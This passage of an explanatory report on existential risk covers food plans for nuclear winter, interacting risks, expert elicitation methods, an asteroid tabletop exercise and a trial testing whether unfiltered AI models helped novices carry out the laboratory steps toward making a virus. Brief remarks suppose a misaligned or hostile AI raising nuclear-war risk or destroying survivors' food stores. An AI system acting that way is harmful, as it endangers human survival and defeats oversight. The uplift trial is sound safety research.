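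The two nuclear wars require different defences. Better warning systems could prevent the accidental war, while diplomacy would do more to prevent the other. Food would help people survive the nuclear winter after the accidental war, so in its last stage that war is more like an asteroid impact than like the other nuclear war. Survivors of the other war would also need to keep the knowledge and tools to rebuild.

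### One food plan for three catastrophes

Blocked sunlight is the clearest case for a shared defence, but its three causes differ greatly in likelihood. If supereruptions occur every 15,000 years on average, the chance of one is about 0.7 per cent per century. The remaining chance of a 3-kilometre asteroid impact this century is about 1 in 1.8 million, roughly 12,000 times lower. Nuclear war could easily be more likely than either. Hellman's figures are consistent with two rates, and even the lower one gives about 10 per cent over a century. Almost all the benefit of a food plan would therefore come from preparing for wars and eruptions, and very little from preparing for asteroids.

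Barrett's comparison of food storage with asteroid tracking included nuclear war, asteroids and comets, but not volcanic eruptions. Adding a 1 in 15,000 annual chance of a supereruption would raise the total risk that his food project addresses by about 18 per cent. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that every supereruption would cause a global catastrophe, and volcanologists are unsure how severe the global effects would be.

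Barrett's project would store a year's food for everyone, at a cost of $1.8 trillion. A cheaper option is to prepare to make resilient foods, which people could still produce after a disaster that ruined ordinary farming. One example is single-cell protein, which comes from edible microbes grown in tanks. Some of these microbes don't need sunlight, so factories could keep growing them in the dark.

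Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, studied a nuclear winter with 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere. They used linear optimisation, in which a computer finds the best combination of choices within given limits. In a food model, the choices might include how much of each food to produce and when to use stored grain. They ran their model with and without global food trade, and concluded that producing resilient foods on a large scale and keeping trade going could potentially feed the world's population.

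Xia and colleagues estimate more than 5 billion deaths from the same amount of soot, but they assume that trade stops. The difference between the two results suggests that the death toll depends on how people respond as well as on how dark and cold it gets. If so, the case for preparing is strong, even though researchers still disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere.

The optimistic result is the best response that the optimisation model's limits allow, not a forecast. Real governments might hoard food, build factories in the wrong places or start too late. Nobody has produced these foods for the whole world in an emergency. Even with enough calories, people could run short of vitamins D, E and K. Many of the studies come from researchers connected with ALLFED, an organisation that promotes resilient foods. That doesn't make their results wrong, but other teams should check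 them.

The same plan would also be much harder to carry out in some of the three catastrophes than in others. Astronomers might see a large asteroid decades ahead, which would give governments time to build food factories. The impact would destroy much of a region, but it wouldn't turn the survivors elsewhere against each other. A nuclear war could begin with half an hour's warning or less, destroy ports and factories, and leave the survivors in hostile blocs with little wish to trade. A plan that relied on new factories and open trade would therefore work best after an asteroid impact, which is the least likely of the three. Planners who want one food plan should design it for nuclear war, with some factories gone and much of the trade stopped. That plan should work at least as well after an eruption or an impact.

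### Where the food plan stops helping

*Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reviews what people could do to prevent famine if either sunlight or infrastructure failed. An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion could damage electrical equipment, and a pandemic could keep workers at home. According to the review, such events could disrupt industrial food production and distribution, whereas a nuclear winter would make crops fail. A factory growing microbes might save lives in a nuclear winter but be useless in a long power cut, when people could still farm by hand. Farming by hand would not solve the problem of weak sunlight.

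In *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures*, Wescombe, Garcia Martínez and colleagues propose a single term for food shortages that overwhelm both governments and companies, whatever the cause. A shared term could help a government make one ministry responsible for the problem, but that ministry would still need different supplies for a world without sunlight than for one without electricity.

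A food plan does even less against pandemics and AI. In a pandemic, spare food helps mainly if the outbreak interrupts supplies or people need to isolate for months. A hostile AI system or a human attacker could destroy the food stores. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that, unlike an asteroid, someone who wants nobody to survive can anticipate survival plans and work around them.

How much the plan would reduce the total risk therefore depends on the probabilities that RAND's authors chose not to focus on. Suppose it halved the existential risk from nuclear war, including the chance of extinction, and did nothing about AI or engineered pathogens. On the superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk from the 2022 tournament, the combined risk from those three causes would fall from 0.464 to 0.427 per cent, or by 8 per cent. On Ord's estimates of existential risk, it would fall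 from about 13.43 to 13.38 per cent, or by only 0.4 per cent. Ord's totals here use his exact figure of 1 in 30 for engineered pathogens, not the rounded 3 per cent. A defence against three small risks can be worth less than a defence against one large risk, unless it is much cheaper.

Other defences apply to more risks. Willis and colleagues recommend a portfolio that favours actions useful against many hazards, such as stronger civil defence and more capable governments, alongside specialised ones such as asteroid deflection. The general measures might also help against a catastrophe nobody has predicted. But it is hard to measure how much a more capable government reduces any one risk, whereas engineers can measure how far a spacecraft moved an asteroid.

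### When one risk changes another

One catastrophe can make another more likely or more damaging, but a list of shared defences treats the risks as separate events. Willis and colleagues describe several such interactions. Climate change could bring people into contact with unfamiliar animals and diseases. A pandemic or nuclear war could leave governments unable to launch a mission against an approaching asteroid. The shock from a very large impact could help trigger a supervolcano.

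AI could raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. Willis and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, or too much reliance on AI, could make such a war more likely. One way this could happen is through early-warning systems. In Baum and colleagues' model, the rate of wars that begin with a mistaken belief in an attack is the rate of false alarms multiplied by the chance that leaders act on one. If an AI system halved the number of false alarms by comparing data from more sensors, but leaders trusted it so much that they became twice as likely to act on those that remained, the rate of such wars would not change.

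An AI evaluator could help estimate how often the system gives a false alarm, but would need someone who understands military decisions to estimate how leaders would respond. US Strategic Command already leaves AI out of the official scope of its nuclear risk assessment. If AI evaluators also left out nuclear command, both groups would miss the interaction even if each did its own job well.

A regional war that never threatens humanity directly could still make a later pandemic harder to contain. Health officials need other countries to report outbreaks and share samples, and governments are less likely to do so when they are fighting or threatening each other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call conditions like this risk factors, because they weaken the defences against many risks at once.

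Their formula allows for this, but it is easy to use wrongly. Suppose each of the three layers fails 10 per cent of the time on average. Multiplying the averages gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three fail. Now suppose that a major war is going on 10 per cent of the time, and that each layer fails half the time during a war. To keep the average at 10 per cent, each layer must fail about 5.6 per cent of the time in peace. The chance that all three fail is then

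0.1 × 0.5³ + 0.9 × 0.056³ ≈ 0.013

or about 13 times as high. The reason is that once prevention has failed, there is an even chance that a war is going on, and in that case the other two layers are weak as well. The formula gives the right answer only if analysts estimate g and e for the conditions in which earlier layers have already failed. Estimates based on ordinary years would be too low.

Similar chains have caused smaller disasters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on an airport runway. Many flights had been diverted to that airport after a terrorist attack at another one. It became so crowded that planes could not use separate routes for taxiing and take-off, which would normally have kept them apart.

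Some interactions reduce a risk. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might delay research on a treatment, but could also make it harder for terrorists to prepare an attack. AI could both speed up vaccine development and help someone make a pathogen. Counting the links between risks therefore doesn't show whether the total risk is higher or lower than separate assessments suggest.

### How researchers model interacting risks

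Systemic risk is the risk that a failure in one part of a system will spread and disrupt the whole. Researchers often begin by listing the features that would let a hazard spread. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), a report by the United Nations disaster agency UNDRR, draws on a literature review and a survey. *What could go wrong?*, an article on the blog Existential Crunch, lists features such as an ability to bypass established responses and a tendency to erode trust and cooperation. An analyst can use such a list to notice that a pathogen and a cyberattack might both damage trust, but not to estimate how much damage either would do.

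A related idea is the polycrisis, in which crises in several global systems become entangled and together do more harm than they would separately. Calculating the combined harm requires a model of how the systems connect.

*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) compares how two catastrophes would affect trade in wheat, maize, soybeans and rice, which supply about 60 per cent of the calories people eat. One is a loss of sunlight from 37 million tonnes of soot, and the other is a global loss of infrastructure, which a severe solar storm or a pandemic could cause. The study uses a network model in which flows of food link countries. Researchers reduce the harvests in the model and recalculate the flows to see which countries lose their imports.

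They describe the food trade as resilient to minor disruptions but vulnerable to major ones. This could happen if countries feed their own people before exporting. A country that harvests 100 million tonnes of grain, eats 60 million and exports 40 million would export 25 per cent less if its harvest fell by 10 per cent, and nothing if its harvest fell by 40 per cent. An importer can find another supplier when one country has a bad year, but not when every exporter's harvest fails at once.

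Studying harvests and trade together is more useful than asking agronomists and trade economists for separate reports. A climate model can predict where crops would fail, but the worst hunger might be in a country that never had a large harvest and relies on imports. Network models of trade can identify such countries in advance, so that governments could arrange supplies or keep larger reserves.

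Interactions between risks can matter a great deal even if they hardly change the probability of any single event. Suppose a severe pandemic and a major war each have a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 1 in 10,000. If a pandemic triples the chance of war that year, the chance of both rises to 3 in 10,000. The overall chance of war rises only from 1 to 1.02 per cent, which a specialist in nuclear war could reasonably ignore.

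The same interaction could be decisive for extinction risk. Suppose that a pandemic or a nuclear war alone leads to extinction one time in 1,000, while the two together do so one time in ten. The interaction would then have raised their combined extinction risk by about two-thirds. Years with both events would account for about 60 per cent of that risk, which separate institutes for pandemics and nuclear war would both miss.

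But the result depends on the one-in-ten figure, for which nobody has direct evidence. This is the main objection to systemic models. Willis and colleagues note that complex systems often behave in ways that researchers cannot predict with any confidence, even when they can observe the parts. The number of possible connections also grows quickly with the number of systems. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count 45 critical systems in Avin's classification. If each could affect every other, there would be 1,980 possible links to estimate, before allowing for three or more systems failing together.

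With so many links, a modeller could adjust enough of them to reproduce almost any past crisis, so a good fit to the past would be weak evidence that the model could predict the next one. People can also find a plausible connection in hindsight between almost any two disasters that happened close together, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against a claim of polycrisis.

Researchers can test parts of these models. For example, they could use a trade network to predict which countries will lose imports after an ordinary harvest failure, publish the prediction and compare it with what happens. But success with small shocks would not show that the model works for large ones. Governments that keep exporting after a 5 per cent loss might ban exports after a 50 per cent loss. Similarly, medicine and mass travel could make a future pandemic unlike the epidemics in the historical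 record.

A stress test checks whether a proposed defence, such as a food plan, would still work if ports closed, electricity failed or a pandemic kept workers at home. If the defence fails in a plausible scenario, planners can improve it without needing a model to estimate how likely that scenario is. Willis and colleagues recommend this approach for deeply uncertain risks. It can reveal a weakness that specialists in separate institutes would overlook, but someone still has to decide whether fixing it is worth the cost.

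Some interactions between risks require more joint work than others. Asteroid researchers and volcanologists could share a finished study of whether an impact might trigger an eruption, because neither group's daily work would change the answer. AI evaluators and specialists in nuclear command need much closer contact, because each new warning system could change how commanders behave, and evaluators need to know how commanders will use the system before deciding what to test.

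## How interdisciplinary work on these risks is carried out

To produce a joint result on a risk, researchers from different disciplines have to agree on the outcome they are studying, map the chain of causes that leads to it, assign each link to a discipline, and define their shared terms. They then pass results from one model to the next and ask experts for judgements where data are lacking. If they produce a plan, they can test it in an exercise before giving it to someone with the authority to act. They often have to return to an earlier step when they find a problem.

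### From a question to a chain of causes

A shared set of questions was enough for RAND's specialists to review each hazard separately, but a joint estimate also needs a single final outcome. Suppose a government asks whether a severe pandemic could cause hunger by keeping people away from work. "Hunger" could mean a week of empty shelves or a year of famine, so the team has to choose an outcome it can estimate, such as the number of people who would get fewer than 1,800 calories a day for at least a month.

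The team then works backwards from that outcome, as an engineer does with a fault tree, and asks at each step what would have to happen first. The table shows one possible chain.

| Link | Who estimates it | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| The disease spreads | Epidemiologists | Number of people ill each week |
| People stay away from work | Psychologists and labour economists | Share of staff absent in each industry |
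| Power stations, ports and food factories close | Engineers | Capacity that remains |
| Food supplies fall | Agronomists and transport specialists | Calories available in each region |
| People go hungry | Economists and nutrition researchers | Number of people below the threshold |

Each group has to produce its result in a form that the next group can use. If epidemiologists reported only the total number of infections, the engineers could not predict whether a power station would close, because that depends on how many staff are away in the same week. Some later results also affect earlier ones, which five separate reports would miss. If food ran short, people might leave home to look for it and spread the disease further, so the epidemiologists would have to run their model again with the results from the end of the chain.

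### Settling the terms

An epidemiologist might count only ill staff as absent, while a power station manager would count everyone who isn't there, including people who are afraid of infection or looking after children. If 20 per cent of staff are ill at the peak of an epidemic and another 20 per cent stay at home for other reasons, a station that needs 70 per cent of its staff would stay open under the first definition and close under the second. Their combined analysis could therefore be wrong even if each did their own calculations correctly.

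Terms for collaboration also vary in meaning. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, call a field transdisciplinary if it studies one phenomenon that appears in many disciplines, such as the way groups combine information. The OECD uses the term for research that includes people who are not researchers. A funder who asked for transdisciplinary proposals without defining the word could receive both kinds.

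Yang and Sandberg also summarise experiments on why some groups perform better than others. Groups whose members know different things tend to do better than groups of similar people, but the members need to share goals and some basic beliefs. How members interact seems to matter more than their individual skill, and groups do better when everyone speaks for roughly the same amount of time. In many of these experiments, small groups worked on set tasks such as brainstorming and negotiation, so individual skill may well matter more in a year-long project where only one person understands the climate model.

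### Passing on a range

A team that passes on only its best estimate can leave out important information. Suppose the power station closes if more than 30 per cent of its staff are absent. The team's best estimate of peak absence is 25 per cent, but it considers every value from 10 to 40 per cent equally likely. Engineers who receive only the best estimate will conclude that the station stays open, but the whole range implies a one-in-three chance that it closes, which might persuade a government to train reserve staff.

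Beard and colleagues warn that teams can also exaggerate the uncertainty by multiplying the ends of several ranges. Independent errors partly cancel, as in the soot estimates for nuclear winter. A simulation avoids this mistake by picking a random value for each number, calculating the outcome and repeating the process thousands of times. If one cause, such as public fear, would raise several numbers at once, the modeller has to make them rise together in the simulation.

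### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports combine work from many disciplines, describes likelihood and confidence separately, because a model's range of outcomes does not show how much to trust the model. The IPCC's likelihood terms have fixed numerical meanings.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
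| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and is not expressed as a number. Chapter authors choose a level by judging how good and how consistent the evidence is. They can therefore call an outcome likely but report only medium confidence in that finding if the evidence is thin or experts disagree.

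The IPCC's scheme is useful for existential risks, but its lowest likelihood category is too broad. The chance of a 3-kilometre asteroid impact this century is about 1 in 1.8 million, and the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. An author could use the scheme to express high confidence in the first figure, which comes from a nearly complete survey, and low confidence in the second. But the scheme labels both risks "exceptionally unlikely", even though the second figure is almost 7,000 times the first. Researchers who borrow the scheme for existential risk would need to report the numbers as well, or add several categories below 1 per cent.

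### Delphi and IDEA, round by round

Where nobody has data for a link, the team can ask experts. An ordinary survey collects their answers once, while in structured elicitation the experts answer, learn what the others think and then answer again.

RAND developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s. In the first round, panel members all answer the same questions. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and asks anyone with an extreme answer to justify it. In the second round, members can revise their answers. The facilitator may run further rounds, in the hope that the panel will converge on the right answer. Beard and colleagues point out that some members may move towards the group's answer to avoid causing trouble, so convergence doesn't prove that the answer is accurate.

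The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions. It does not aim for consensus. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues set out its steps in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*.

1. At an opening meeting, the organisers explain the purpose and go through the questions. Experts agree not to discuss the questions with each other until after the first round.
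2. In Round 1, each expert privately gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then says how sure they are that the truth lies within the range. For the probability of a single event, they skip the last part.
3. An analyst puts all the ranges on the same scale, averages them, and shows everyone the results under code names.
4. The experts discuss the results. The facilitator asks what could make the true value higher or lower, and the experts compare evidence and clear up differences in how they understood the question.
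5. In Round 2, each expert privately gives a final estimate, and the analyst averages these.

Experts give the extremes first so that they don't fix on a best guess and then choose a narrow range around it. To put the ranges on the same scale, the analyst stretches or shrinks them:

new lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

B is the expert's best guess, L and U are the expert's lower and upper limits, C is the expert's stated confidence and S is the confidence level the analyst wants. An expert might give a best guess of 100 and be 60 per cent sure that the true value lies between 70 and 160. If the analyst wants a confidence level of 80 per cent, the range becomes 60 to 180.

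In one test, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. The average in Round 1 was 10.16, although all but one of the experts had answered 0.50 or less. After a discussion, three of them revised their estimates, including the one with the extreme answer, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. The discussion helped, but most of the improvement came from correcting one answer, and the median in Round 1 would already have been 0.50 or less.

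The choice of average could matter much more for rare catastrophes, because experts' estimates often differ by factors of a thousand. If five experts put a probability at 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, the mean is about 2 per cent and the median is 0.1 per cent. The mean depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. Hemming and colleagues recommend the mean because it is simple, but they acknowledge two large studies in which averaging experts' ranges did worse than fitting a probability distribution to each expert's answers and combining the distributions.

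They suggest 10 to 20 experts with varied backgrounds. Evidence suggests that groups gain little accuracy beyond 6 to 12 members, and that age, publications and reputation are poor guides to who will judge well. In a separate test, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) found that pooled judgements almost always beat individual ones. The private second round also offers some protection against group pressure. Yang and Sandberg cite an experiment in which a committed minority of about 25 per cent, equivalent to three people in a panel of 12, changed the conventions of a whole group.

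A small team can carry out the IDEA procedure. Preparation takes two weeks to four months, and collecting the answers, partly by email, takes another two to six weeks. But nobody can check a panel's answer about human extinction, so the evidence for IDEA comes from questions about reefs, politics and engineering whose answers later became known.

### Scanning for risks that nobody has listed

Delphi can also produce a list instead of a number. In a horizon scan, experts look for developments that could become important but have received little attention. In 2017 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues published a scan of biological engineering that began with 70 possible issues and ended with 20. A follow-up led by Luke Kemp in 2020 had 38 participants, who scored the proposed issues privately, discussed the leading ones and scored them again. They also finished with 20 issues, ranging from the malicious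 use of chemicals that act on the brain to genetic changes that spread through populations of farm pests.

A scan like this can draw attention to a threat that no one has included in a fault tree. It does not show how dangerous each issue is or how many threats exist, since 20 is just a convenient length for a list.

### Experts who rejected the question

Some experts will not give a probability. According to Beard and colleagues, the infectious disease specialists who at first told David Manheim that no natural disease could kill a billion people also had little practice thinking about probabilities.

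Manheim changed the question by pointing out that other natural events could be catastrophic and asking the specialists for a fundamental reason why a disease could not be. He then asked what properties such a disease would need, which drew on their knowledge of how diseases spread and kill. Most gave useful answers that agreed reasonably well. Only one still considered such a pandemic impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it in time.

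That objection was more useful than the original refusal because it was no longer about the biology of disease, and researchers who study hospitals and governments could test it against past outbreaks. The reframing therefore showed which other discipline the project needed.

Reframing may also lead people to overestimate how likely an event is, because they have just imagined it in detail. A persistent interviewer could create agreement rather than uncover what experts already believed. Manheim's study was unpublished when Beard and colleagues described it, so other researchers could not check how much the experts had changed their views or why. The experts also refused to let him quote them, because they thought that even discussing such an extreme event could damage their reputations.

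### Novices in the laboratory, with and without AI

Experts' judgements are a substitute for data, but sometimes a team can collect the data itself. Biosecurity specialists worry that AI could help untrained people make a dangerous virus, and AI models do well on written biology tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether the models' knowledge helps beginners in the laboratory.

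The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They all had a four-hour lesson in using AI, and then an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks they could attend 39 four-hour sessions, in which they worked towards set goals without written instructions or help from staff.

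The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that is not known to cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| The trial team's assumption when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
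| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The forecasters overestimated both groups' results and expected a large benefit from AI that did not appear in the trial. The trial is one of the few direct checks on expert judgement about a link in a catastrophic risk model.

The trial had too few successes to rule out an effect of AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about three-quarters in the success rate to an increase of 2.6 times. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Other results favoured AI slightly. About 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, against 55 per cent of the other group. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of 21 intermediate steps, out of the 22 that the trial tracked.

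Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Using the same model, they estimated that AI makes completing the three core tasks only 1.3 times as likely. A risk modeller would do better to use this estimate for the whole sequence than to multiply 1.4 by itself for each core task, which gives nearly three times.

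The trial joined methods that researchers usually use separately:

- Laboratory biology supplied the tasks and an objective test of success for each one.
- AI evaluation guided the choice of models, through their scores on biology tests. The trial used versions without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.
- Statistics supplied the random assignment, and a plan for the analysis that the team registered before learning who was in which group.
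- Specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security advised on the design and decided whether it was safe to publish the results.
- Questionnaires and usage records, which are common tools in psychology, helped explain the outcome.

Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The AI models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes in DNA sequences that a beginner might not notice. Neither a written biology test nor a laboratory trial that recorded only success or failure could have shown this.

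Policymakers can't use the trial as an estimate of today's risk. Developers have replaced the models it tested, the participants did not have to obtain their own materials, and they did each task separately rather than as one complete project. Two of the funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, each had a representative on the advisory board, but Hong and colleagues write that funders had no authority over the design.

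### An asteroid exercise with two clocks

Rehearsing the response to a threat can reveal problems that models leave out, because the people who would have to act take part. NASA and FEMA have held joint exercises on asteroid threats since 2013. The fifth, held in Maryland on 2 and 3 April 2024, had about 95 participants from space agencies, US government departments and the United Nations, and was the first to include people from other countries.

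In the scenario, an asteroid had a 72 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 14 years, according to NewsNation's *NASA simulates asteroid heading toward Earth in defense exercise*. It was between 60 and 800 metres across, most likely 100 to 320. Nobody would be able to observe it again for seven months, and the participants had to decide what to do in the meantime.

NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* (2024) describes a chain of preparation like the one for pandemic hunger. Astronomers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory designed the asteroid scenario, and a team at NASA's Ames Research Center calculated the damage the asteroid would cause. Two nuclear weapons laboratories, Livermore and Los Alamos, modelled ways to deflect it, and engineers elsewhere used these models to design possible missions. The State Department and the United Nations advised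 on working with other countries.

The report identifies 13 gaps, and the most instructive concern time. Leviticus Lewis, a FEMA employee who works with NASA, told NPR (Greenfieldboyce, 2024) that emergency managers would have trouble giving resources to a distant threat while dealing with tornadoes and hurricanes. They see 14 years as a long time, but it can be very short for an engineer. A push like the one DART gave Dimorphos would take about 25 years to move an asteroid by one Earth radius, and the mission would take years to build before that. NASA found that the schedules for space missions, disaster planning and public information depend on each other in ways that participants had not fully appreciated. If officials waited until emergency planning felt urgent, it could be too late to deflect the asteroid.

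Funding was a similar problem. Inspecting the asteroid with a spacecraft was the best way to clarify the danger, and many participants wanted to do this as soon as possible, but they doubted that governments would pay for a spacecraft until the danger was clearer.

Other gaps concerned authority. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group can recommend a mission, but United Nations member states decide whether to fly one, and some participants had not fully understood the group's role. Nobody had settled how governments would choose a mission or how much risk they would accept. There was also no international body for disaster preparation, as there was for asteroid warnings and space missions. SpacePolicyOnline's *Tabletop Exercise Illuminates Gaps in Responding to Theoretical Asteroid Threats* (2024), however, quotes Lindley Johnson of NASA as saying that the "largest gap" was not knowing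 the whole population of asteroids. He could be right, since even a perfect decision process would not help against an asteroid that nobody had found.

Ninety-one per cent of the participants who returned feedback forms felt better prepared. This is weak evidence, because people can feel prepared without being so. A better test is whether the gaps an exercise reveals are later closed. The previous exercise, in 2022, revealed 11 gaps, and two years later NASA reported workshops or studies on several of them. But radar was still inadequate, and NASA had not further developed its strategy for correcting false information.

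NASA's *TTX5 quicklook report* explains that the 2024 exercise also took place at a single moment in the scenario. The 2022 exercise moved through four. The 2024 participants therefore never had to change their minds as the odds shifted. Officials had to respond to that kind of change in early 2025, when the estimated odds for 2024 YR4 rose and then collapsed.

### Handing over the plan

Claire Craig, whose work Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh summarise, observes that politicians fear failing to act when they should, while scientists fear reporting a finding that turns out to be unsound. A scientist who waits for better evidence and a minister who wants an answer quickly may therefore both be doing their jobs properly.

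They can reduce this conflict by agreeing on a rule before the results arrive. In the pandemic example, the government might promise to train reserve staff for power stations if the estimated chance of widespread hunger exceeded 5 per cent. The researchers would then know how precise their estimate had to be, and the minister could not easily change the standard after seeing the cost. NASA's recommendations after the exercise include a similar framework for space missions, with the last date on which governments could choose each option.

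It also helps to involve the decision-maker from the start. In a project using the IDEA protocol, the "problem owner", the person who needs the answer, reviews the questions before the experts see them. A food minister who needs to know how much grain to store can say so before the team estimates the number of hungry people instead. Involving the decision-maker makes the work transdisciplinary in the OECD's sense.

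### Research centres

A permanent centre can keep specialists in contact for longer than a single project, which might borrow them for only a few months. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, for example, organised a conference on catastrophic risk and helped turn many of its papers into a special issue of the journal *Futures*. The issue covered subjects as different as city planning, volcanoes and the treaty banning chemical weapons. One paper proposed a group in the British Parliament to represent future generations, and its authors launched the group in January 2018. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh also note that some older organisations had widened their scope by then, including the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

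People who belong to two organisations can connect them without a new institution. Wintle held posts at both a biosecurity centre in Melbourne and the Cambridge centre when she helped write the guide to IDEA, and Lewis links FEMA to NASA in the same way. This takes few resources, but the connection may end when one person changes jobs.

Centres can also close, as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford did on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed growing administrative difficulties with the university's Faculty of Philosophy, of which it was part. It wrote that the faculty had frozen the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. This is the institute's own account and may not give the full reasons, but the institute did need a single department's permission to hire, even though its work ranged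 from AI to biosecurity.

Some organisations active in 2026 have a narrower focus. Active Site, whose staff ran most of the laboratory trial, published the results in February, and METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Luca Righetti of METR was also one of the trial's two senior authors. The trial needed people who understood AI models and people who understood cell cultures, but not people who study asteroids or nuclear war.

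## Incentives, quality control and the dispute over pluralism

Researchers from several disciplines can work together only if someone funds the project and taking part doesn't damage their careers. The philosopher Adrian Currie, in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2018), argues that existential risk needs more exploratory research than scientific careers reward. Other critics want the field to include a wider range of disciplines, moral views and people. Their opponents ask how anyone would decide what to leave out.

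### Exploratory research and scientific careers

Currie describes research as a search through possible answers. In a cold search, scientists try answers close to those they already think likely. In a hot search, they jump to distant ones. In his example, the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 continues with 9 if it lists the odd numbers, with 11 if it is 1 followed by the odd primes, and with 2 if it is the decimal expansion of 359/2645. Most people would guess 9. Someone making a hot search would be more willing to try unusual rules like the other two, and would often be wrong.

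Currie calls a community creative if its members are likely to explore a wide range of answers between them, whether or not they are adventurous as individuals. Cautious researchers can do this if they start from very different assumptions. If researchers don't share their failures, even bold ones may keep repeating them.

In his terms, a community is well adapted if its incentives promote the results people want, given the evidence its members can get and the obstacles they face. Scientists can respond sensibly to their incentives and still belong to a badly adapted community. For example, if journals won't publish negative results, researchers have good reason to avoid projects likely to produce them, even if such a result would show that an expensive defence doesn't work.

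Drawing on work by the philosopher Kyle Stanford, Currie argues that modern science mostly rewards cold searches. Since the Second World War, scientists have depended on grants that their peers help to award, usually for projects with explicit goals. The head of a large laboratory who pursues an unusual idea also puts the careers of junior staff at risk. According to a 2017 editorial in *Nature*, only three or four in every hundred UK PhD students would get a permanent university post. Those odds give a young researcher a strong reason to choose a safe topic.

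He thinks existential risks call for hotter searches. Many have no precedent, they involve systems whose parts researchers can't isolate, and nobody knows the full list of possible risks. He compares the field to conservation biology, where people from many disciplines may have to recommend action before the evidence is complete. Palaeontologists also work with scarce evidence, and he thinks they succeed by borrowing whatever methods help and by speculating in ways that suggest new tests.

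This is convincing for unfamiliar risks but much less so for asteroids, since astronomers made most of their progress by repeating the same kind of survey for decades. Currie accepts that not every existential risk has the features he lists. He also concedes that his definition doesn't clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one, so a funder who rewarded unusual ideas just for being unusual would pay for many bad ones. He mentions possible reforms, including grants for exploratory research and journals that publish any methodologically sound result, but leaves open which would work. Because trials of such reforms would put scientists' livelihoods at risk, he suggests safety nets.

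Currie's argument also gives less support to interdisciplinary work than it may appear to. By his definition, four separate institutes of cautious specialists could form a creative community, because an astronomer and an epidemiologist start from such different assumptions. The institutes would miss answers that lie between their fields and risks that belong to none of them. Currie does think that disciplinary boundaries leave such gaps, but a few people might be enough to explore them.

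### How much disagreement a community needs

Mathematical models of scientific communities give a more precise account of when variety helps. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, review models of transient diversity, a period in which scientists test several theories before they settle on one. If that period is too short, they can settle on a wrong theory, as happened in research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 an influential but flawed study convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, so they blamed ulcers on stomach acid. The study's conclusion stood until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall challenged it in 1983.

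In a typical model, each scientist repeatedly chooses between options, such as two treatments, sees whether the choice worked and shares the result with some colleagues. Everyone picks the option that currently looks best, so a run of bad luck can lead them all to abandon the better treatment. Nobody then collects the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

Suppose an old treatment cures 50 per cent of patients and a new one would cure 60 per cent. Researchers try the new treatment on ten patients and abandon it if fewer than five recover. They have a 17 per cent chance of abandoning the better treatment. If five groups each ran their own trial without knowing the others' results, the chance that all five would abandon it is about 1 in 8,000.

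If the new treatment cures only 40 per cent, there is a 37 per cent chance that researchers continue with it after a single shared trial. With five separate trials, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one group does. Keeping groups apart makes it less likely that everyone abandons a good idea because of an unlucky result, but it also prolongs work on bad ideas.

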